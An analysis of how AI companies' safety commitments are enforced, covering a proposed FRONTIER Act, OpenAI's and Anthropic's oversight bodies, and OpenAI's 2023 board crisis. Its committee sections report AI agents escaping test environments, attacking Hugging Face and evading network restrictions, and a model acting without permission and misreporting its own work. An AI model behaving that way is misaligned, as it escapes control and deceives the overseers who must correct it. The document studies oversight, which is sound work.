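The referral is mandatory, but the Secretary may decide not to issue an emergency order. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary rules on the developer's appeal, whichever comes first. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

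Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, the developer appeals on March 5, and the Secretary rejects the appeal on March 20. The order would lapse on March 27. If the Secretary had not issued a final order by then, the developer could resume, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts. These limits protect developers from an open-ended shutdown based on preliminary evidence, but a slow or distracted official could let a dangerous model back into use.

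*FRONTIER Act section by section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary alone can therefore block this last step, however many automatic deadlines come before it, and no other federal official could step in.

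### Whether the company has to adopt the fix

A company could meet every deadline in the verification procedure and still refuse to correct the problem. It could reply on day 14 that it disagreed with the verifier and planned to change nothing. The verifier would call this inadequate on day 21, and the company would forward the opinion and publish the assessment on day 30. Section 5 of the bill, which contains the procedure, penalises a developer that refuses the verifier access, fails to answer, fails to publish or misrepresents material facts in its post-assessment report, but it does not expressly penalise one that rejects a recommendation.

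A developer could still be violating section 4, which, like California's law, requires it to comply with its own framework. If the framework promised an outside test and the developer skipped it, the developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply, whether or not the verifier had recommended the test. But section 4 alone would not require the developer to run a second, harder test that the verifier recommended but the framework had never promised.

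Section 3 might fill this gap. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This clause may refer to verifiers correcting their own work, because it is in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, and only they hold licences under the bill. But under the same list, applicants must explain how they would prescribe corrective action for the deficiencies they find and assess whether it happens. The Under Secretary could cite this to support a rule that binds developers, though a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

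Without a deadline for corrections, the bill's enforcement pyramid lacks a middle step. A company that refuses a recommendation its framework doesn't cover would face bad publicity and perhaps another assessment. The next sanction is an emergency order, which the Secretary can use only when catastrophe is imminent. Neither suits a serious danger that might take a year to develop. The sponsors could fix this in the revised text by setting a date by which the company must either make the correction or persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

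### The same breach under two procedures

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release, but the developer releases one without that test. Under the bill, a verifier reports this in an adverse assessment on March 1, 2027. Under Anthropic's current rules, the company's own investigators confirm an employee's complaint about it on the same day. The comparison assumes that the bill is in force and that Anthropic had promised such a test, last updated its board on February 26, and published its Risk Report on February 15.

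| Date | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under Anthropic's present rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company, the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who have opted in receive the assessment | The investigators know; they must tell the board "promptly" if they find a material safety risk |
| March 15 | The verifier has the company's written answer | No deadline |
| March 22 | The company knows whether the verifier considers its answer adequate | No deadline |
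| March 31 | The Under Secretary has the verifier's opinion, and the public can read a redacted assessment | No deadline |
| After March | The verifier's next assessment is due by September 1 | The board hears by late May at its quarterly update; the public may learn from the next Risk Report, due by mid-August |

Anthropic could move much faster than this, since its officer could tell the directors within an hour and arrange the missing test that week. The rules matter most when somebody would prefer to wait. If the officer decided that the skipped test posed no material safety risk, as Anthropic decided about its breaches in 2024, the directors might not learn of it for twelve weeks. The next Risk Report would have to mention the test only if skipping it counted as a noteworthy departure from the practices Anthropic had described.

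The bill is better at informing people outside the company, but it does not require anyone to tell the board. A chief executive could handle the whole exchange with the verifier without the directors seeing it until publication, whereas Anthropic's quarterly updates would at least reach them. The public would also learn less than the table might suggest, because the company has to publish the original assessment but not the verifier's later opinion on whether the company's response was good enough.

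The two procedures may also detect the breach at different times. An employee could complain to Anthropic the day after the release, whereas a verifier that reports every six months might not describe the breach until much later.

Neither procedure automatically takes the model off sale during March. An attorney general could seek up to $1 million a day under section 4, or $31 million for the month. If the model earned $5 million a day, as in the invented example of a skipped test, the developer would take in $155 million that month.

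### What an internal ladder needs

A developer could write a timetable like the bill's into its own framework without waiting for Congress. Each step should name the office that receives the case and a deputy to receive it if the post is vacant or its holder is away. A promise to "notify the board" doesn't specify which director must be told or whether a line in a long briefing paper is enough. If one independent director has to acknowledge each case in writing, there will be a record of when that director knew.

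Deadlines should run from an event that the accused cannot postpone. Many of those in Anthropic's policy and the bill run instead from somebody's determination. Internal deadlines could run from the day an employee files a complaint. If the investigators had not reached a decision after 14 days, the case would move to the next escalation step as though they had confirmed the complaint.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody acts. Under the bill's emergency powers, the model returns to use by default. The company could instead hold back its next release until a committee votes to let it proceed. Executives who wanted the release would then have a strong reason to bring the case to a vote, whereas under the usual default of letting it go ahead, they would benefit from keeping the case off the agenda.

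Such a hold would be excessive for a minor breach. If a document were two days late, the default could be for the company to publish a notice of the delay. Serious breaches justify a stronger default, provided the committee can meet within days. The committee could grant one extension, for a fixed number of days and with written reasons, as long as nobody involved in the breach took part in the decision.

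Anyone who approved the disputed release or was responsible for the missing test should step aside. At Anthropic, that could remove both the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, so the framework should name their substitutes in advance. An executive who chose a replacement after the complaint arrived might pick a subordinate.

Under these rules, an employee's complaint about the skipped test could follow the bill's dates. The investigators and the independent director would both receive the complaint on March 1. The executive in charge of the release would answer it by March 15, and someone who had not worked on the model would evaluate the answer by March 22. If the committee had not accepted a cure by March 31, the hold on new releases would begin that day.

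The untested model would still be on sale throughout March, so the escalation ladder also needs a faster route. An investigator who believed the model was dangerous could be required to tell the committee within 24 hours, and the committee could suspend the model immediately. This deadline is shorter than the bill's 72 hours, but an investigator inside the company needs less time to pass on a warning than an outside organisation needs to prepare a formal referral. The investigator should also be able to go directly to the committee when a manager disagrees, because otherwise the manager could block the warning by asking for more evidence.

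## Standing oversight committees at AI companies

An escalation ladder works only if someone at the top can act. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a permanent body above their managers that might fill this role. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors and has some say over its Risk Reports. Neither company has specifically assigned its body to rule on broken commitments. How well either body could do so depends on who picks its members, what information they receive without asking, what they can stop, who works for them, and whether they publish their decisions.

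### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which is the first body to consider a risky model. Under OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, the group advises the leaders on whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the leaders make the decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The group has a looser role in this document. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". A company lawyer could argue that this lets OpenAI release a model without a recommendation from the group. This matters because California can fine OpenAI for breaking commitments in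 this document, but probably not for breaking stricter ones that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decision, demand more information and stop the release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, says that the company may review its determinations with the advisory group and that the committee oversees those determinations. It is unclear which decisions the company must take to the group.

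If the advisory group considers a model's safeguards inadequate, but the chief executive overrules it and schedules the release for the following week, the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no rule for referring the disagreement to the committee. The committee could still intervene if it found out in time. To ensure that it does, OpenAI could require the group's chair to notify the committee whenever the company's leaders reject a recommendation, and delay the release until the committee replies.

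### How the committee gained the power to halt releases

OpenAI's board formed a safety committee on May 28, 2024, after the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling the most extreme dangers of AI. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Its other members were five employees, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review, within 90 days, the company's safety processes, which Altman and the five employees helped to run.

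According to OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, joined its safety committee while Altman was still a member. In September 2024 the company removed Altman and the employees from the committee and made Kolter its chair. The other members included D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that the new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

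Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* describes the committee as overseeing releases alongside the full board, which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model that the other directors wanted to release. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"* questions how independent the committee could be when all its members were also OpenAI directors. It contrasts the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and has no Meta directors on it.

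The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have opposed the reorganisation, but both agreed not to after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

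Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

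The power to hold a model back would be very useful in a dispute over a commitment. If a developer skipped a promised test and argued that the wording did not require it, a committee with this power could hold the model back until somebody ran the test, without first having to establish a breach. For a model that has not yet gone on sale, this has much the same effect as suspension during cure.

The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve its actions on safety and security. On these matters, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. For example, a director could oppose a delay because it would keep a useful safety tool from the public, but not because it would cost the company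 $100 million in sales.

OpenAI can't cancel the California agreement alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. This makes the committee's powers harder to remove than a promise in a safety framework. But the agreement requires only advance notice to the attorney general for material changes to the committee's authority. It sets no minimum notice period for these changes, though OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain others, such as a new mission for the company. If OpenAI tried to eliminate the committee's power to halt releases, California could cite the clause in which OpenAI agreed that the committee would keep it.

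### Who sits on the committee and what they see

The California agreement names Kolter as the committee's first chair under the new structure but does not specify who appoints or removes members. The foundation's board presumably has that power, since the committee is part of it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the reorganisation, reported in September that Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, and Taylor chairs both. The foundation can formally remove the company's directors, but most of the foundation's directors would be voting to remove themselves.

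The attorneys general anticipated this problem. They required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the foundation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and has since founded a research nonprofit and evaluated frontier models for the US government, so the committee gained a member who can question the company's technical arguments in detail. He also seems willing to disagree in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asked the world to judge developers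 by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

As chair, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, along with any other safety information they get. This is a strong right because he doesn't have to know what to ask for. However, it covers only information that has reached the directors, so if a manager keeps a problem from them, nothing in the agreement automatically brings it to Kolter.

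The events before OpenAI's most serious known incident show why standing oversight matters. In July 2026, about 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own account, responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later.

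No public account shows whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked for the tests to stop. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The company could also require staff to notify Kolter directly within a day whenever an agent gets out of a test environment.

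There may be many such notices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, filed the lawsuit on November 16. The defendants include the company and the foundation. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack resulted from a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

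The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff, though the company may have given them help that it has not disclosed. Without staff, they must rely mostly on the people whose work they are checking to explain the test results. Managers should not be able to deny the committee resources, because the California agreement obliges the company to give the foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could therefore ask for a small team of investigators who report only to the committee.

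### What the committee is known to have done

The committee reviewed the safety of o1, an early reasoning model, before its release in September 2024. Most of what outsiders know about the committee's later work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

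Kolter's remarks that OpenAI's committee has delayed models are good evidence that it does more than read briefings. But his published remarks do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons. The length matters because a company that accepts a two-day delay without complaint might react very differently to a request for two months. The attorneys general did not require the committee to publish its decisions, and the contract that sets out its approval right is not public. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and why the committee delayed models.

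OpenAI's possible breach of its Preparedness Framework would have been a natural case for the committee. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it had intended to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI then classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without making the update.

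OpenAI could reply that it had only stated an intention, and it did take other precautions. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra until the work could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Eleven days later it announced that it would revise the framework. Still, somebody should have decided whether the missing update broke a commitment and set a date for finishing the update, and nothing public suggests that the committee did either.

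### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not do so, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal.

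The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its instructions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Jain told the Journal that it had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep working on the underlying model.

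None of these accounts identifies who made the decision. Jain's managers may have made it on her team's advice, or the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it. The Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on it, approved it afterwards or played no part. Kolter's testimony does not settle the question, because he gave it four months earlier.

The answer would affect what other companies can learn from the case. If managers shelved the model themselves, OpenAI's ordinary safety testing was enough to stop a product it wanted to sell, but the committee's power remains untested in a major dispute. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to release the model, a body of part-time directors has shown that it can withhold a flagship model. OpenAI could say in one sentence who made the decision, without revealing anything sensitive about the model.

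It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and a model would not cross any of them just by misreporting its own work to a user. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate standard for alignment, but the published accounts don't include a pass mark. An enforcer can hold the next model to the same standard only if somebody has written it down.

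Eight days before the announcement, OpenAI had to stop a different model much more quickly. During training on September 20, an agent got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted much of the work on its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

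A committee of directors could hardly have met within those two and a half hours, so the staff on duty need the authority to stop a run immediately, without fear of punishment for a false alarm. The committee is better suited to deciding whether work can resume, because that decision can wait a few days and the staff who lost time to the pause may be too eager to end it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

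Anthropic set up its trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake in the company a say in who runs it. Under the terms it announced that year, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority within four years. The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change these arrangements without the trustees' consent. This exception matters more because the company plans to list its shares, and a listing could change who holds those votes.

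The trust's power over board seats gives directors a reason to take it seriously, but that power works slowly. If the board ignored a skipped safety test, the trust could replace directors it had elected and hope the new ones acted differently, but by then the untested model might have been on sale for months.

The trust has more immediate but narrow powers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It normally receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and it has no right to reverse their decision.

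The trust has a veto, alongside the board, only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would pose similar risks anyway. A company could use that argument to justify almost anything its rivals were already doing, so it makes sense to require approval from people who do not profit from the result.

The weak point of the approval rule is that the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about competitors' risks played a "major role". The chief executive and the officer are responsible for the report that presents the argument, so they could describe those risks as a minor consideration and approve the report themselves. The rule also covers only Risk Reports, not the shorter analyses that Anthropic publishes when it releases a much more capable model between reports. The trust would have a firmer veto if it could decide for itself that a case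 needed its approval.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report. The trust can also veto the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings on the company's models and safety measures. The reviews give the trustees expert advice that does not depend on Anthropic's staff. But because reviewers have 30 days to comment, the trustees might have to vote on a report before they can read the reviewers' opinion, unless they insist on waiting. Anthropic hopes that future reviews will be finished before the vote, and writes that it may later require this.

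None of these powers deals directly with breaches. Anthropic's quarterly updates on suspected noncompliance go to the board, and the policy does not require anyone to send them to the trust. If the Risk Report due by mid-February 2027 failed to appear, the trustees would probably notice, since they should have received a copy. But they could not order an outside review of a missing report, and the policy gives them no power to delay a release until the report appeared. Anthropic could fix part of this by also sending the quarterly updates to the trust, which would take almost no extra work.

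The table compares OpenAI's two bodies with Anthropic's trust.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | OpenAI's leaders | Presumably the foundation's board | The existing trustees, under the 2023 terms |
| What it sees without asking | Evidence on models' capabilities and safeguards | The chair sees whatever the company's board receives | Risk Reports after executives approve them, and regular briefings |
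| What it can stop | Nothing; it makes recommendations | Any release | A decision that relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| Staff and advisers | Its members work for OpenAI | No dedicated staff known in September 2026, but the foundation can demand them | It can request outside reviews; the policy provides no staff |
| Publication | No known duty to publish its advice | No duty to publish its decisions | No duty to publish its decisions; outside reviews may be public or private |

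The committee has more power over releases, but the trust is more independent of the company's management. A developer designing a new enforcement body could combine these strengths by letting outsiders with no stake in the company choose the members of a committee that can halt a release.

### Review bodies at Google DeepMind and Naver

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names three internal councils that may approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. These councils can draw on a great deal of expertise and may catch many problems early. But the framework does not give the final decision to a body outside management,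 so it offers little protection against a decision that Google's senior executives strongly favour.

The South Korean company Naver, whose board-level risk committee got a good score from Stelling and colleagues, describes three levels of review in its framework. Staff from different teams discuss risks at its Future AI Center, a working group decides which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The escalation route is clear, but the working group can keep an issue from the board by deciding that it is not important enough. Naver could guard against this by giving the directors a list of the issues the working group held back.

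### What the EU code asks of developers

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the organisation (Measure 8.1 of the safety and security chapter). The code describes one arrangement that would normally meet this commitment. The executives who run research or product development manage the risks of their own work, and an executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors them. An internal auditor or someone similar checks that the system is adequate. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the whole process, though a smaller company can give this role to a single director.

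This separation would prevent some of the conflicts that arise when one person approves a decision and later investigates it. But a company can satisfy Measure 8.1 with a committee that has no power to halt a release. The measure also sets no deadline for the committee to respond to a breach.

For the EU, OpenAI assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, receives material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* "for oversight", a weaker role than approving them. OpenAI does not explain in the framework how the two bodies would work together if the Irish directors found a serious problem with a model also sold in the United States.

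OpenAI reviews its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year and promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU code. It does not set a deadline for the plan or name anyone who must approve it. OpenAI could turn this promise into a cure period by giving itself 30 days to carry out the plan and sending unfinished cases to the Safety and Security Committee, which could then hold back the next release.

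## OpenAI's board and its chief executive in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode is the best-documented case of an internal body using its strongest power against the head of an AI company, because many of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

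That testimony is limited as evidence because Musk owns a competing AI company and his lawyers used the episode to attack Altman's honesty. On May 18, 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, so no court has decided whose account of the dismissal is right.

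### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both and could dismiss the chief executive. In 2018 OpenAI told prospective investors that the directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit alone. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman worked for the company, as did its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

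In a 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule works only if the directors know what the company is about to release.

### The concerns that reached the directors

Toner testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was not surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

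Other complaints concerned the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. McCauley testified that Altman told the directors the panel had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed only one, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel.

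The directors also believed Altman had not been candid about his interest in an OpenAI start-up fund. Altman said in court that he had held the interest temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from the fund.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A vote became feasible after several directors left for unrelated reasons.

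At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, including the company lawyer who could have said whether he had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. Nearly two years later, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel. He testified that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The memo had suggested other people for the board to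 interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest.

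Altman testified that the directors gave him the same explanation and refused to elaborate. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either. He testified that the directors never gave him clear reasons, and he called their handling of the decision "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

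That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

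On Sunday, November 19, the board said it stood by its decision, and that night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. By Monday morning Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new research group, and Nadella had offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. Staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned and reinstated him.

More than 750 people signed within days. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

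On November 21, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible new directors by text. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes an exhibit in which Nadella objected to two candidates. He acknowledged in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky, and Altman asked the group whether they could accept him. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

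The directors accepted the three-person board. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. When OpenAI formally reinstated him on November 29, he wrote that Sutskever would not be a director either (Fortune, 2023). Only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had signed the dismissal.

### What the directors, Altman and the review concluded

The former directors have complained about Altman's general conduct rather than one particular offence. Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Their complaint was serious even if every model OpenAI released was safe, because part-time directors who cannot rely on management's reports have no good way to tell whether the company is keeping its commitments.

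David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, took a similar view. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one, the board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depended on facts that Musk's side still had to prove.

Altman told the jury he had not been trying to deceive the board and attributed the conflict partly to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He described himself as honest and trustworthy.

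The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

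These conclusions mean the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but did not have to. The main factual dispute remains open because the published summary does not state whether he misled them about ChatGPT, the safety panel or the fund.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Shear had already publicly denied that a specific disagreement about safety caused it. Both statements are compatible with McCauley's testimony, since a director can lose trust in an executive over false reports about safety reviews without thinking that any particular model is dangerous. But readers who know only the summary could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dispute.

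According to OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Summers chose the law firm and oversaw its work. Altman had proposed both of them as directors while negotiating his return, so outsiders had reason to want the full report. Researchers have studied the same problem at other companies, where directors must judge the chief executive under whom they joined the board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he was too far removed from the review to assess it.

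After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. It also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The three new directors elected at the same time included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts.

### Formal and practical power

A body has formal power if the rules let it make a decision, and practical power if enough people then act on that decision. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the practical power, because the people who had to carry on without him refused to. The dismissal was reversed without going to court.

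The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them as a group. They could expect to continue the same work under the same leader, whereas an engineer who quits alone risks losing income and colleagues. The board could have replaced a few executives, but not most of the staff.

Many of those employees also had money at stake. Altman testified that he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, so every other executive whose support the board needed stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Sutskever said he had not worried about his shares that weekend. By May 2026 he valued his stake at about $7 billion. Nobody has shown how much equity influenced the people who signed the letter, and many may have signed because they trusted Altman or were angry at the board.

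OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power as well as money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion over five years, and Nadella said in an interview about the crisis that his company was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that "below" meant computing and that he had wanted to reassure customers. Zilis found the remark terrifying because she heard it as a claim of complete control. Microsoft did not have to threaten to cut off computing power to have leverage, because the directors could not easily have rebuilt OpenAI without the supplier that had just hired its former chief executive.

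The board weakened its position further by not explaining itself. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and later testified that their process could not be trusted. Toner complained that Murati had helped to cause the dismissal but would not tell her own team so. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would determine the outcome.

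The directors' explanation was vague, so others offered their own. On November 19, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with his boss, according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026). Someone who believed that would have seen the dismissal as the result of a personal feud. The directors may have stayed vague to protect the executives who had confided in them, but it meant asking staff to accept their leader's dismissal on the word of four people, two of whom many employees probably barely knew.

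### Analysis: would a formal procedure have changed the result?

As far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI's directors had no written procedure for giving notice, allowing a cure period and escalating. Whether one would have helped is a matter of judgement.

Under a formal procedure, the board could have responded to ChatGPT's launch by notifying Altman in December 2022 that he must tell the directors about major releases in advance and send them the safety panel's own records. He would have had thirty days to arrange this. If he had later withheld or misstated something, the case would have gone automatically to the independent directors, along with his written answer. By November 2023 they might have had several dated examples to show staff and Microsoft, instead of a memo built mostly on one executive's screenshots.

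Such a procedure would have met the review's main criticisms, because Altman would have had a chance to respond and somebody would have had to investigate. It would also have protected him, since the board could have dropped the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo if the company lawyer had confirmed his account. The procedure might even have won over Murati, who objected to how the directors acted and wanted better reasons from them.

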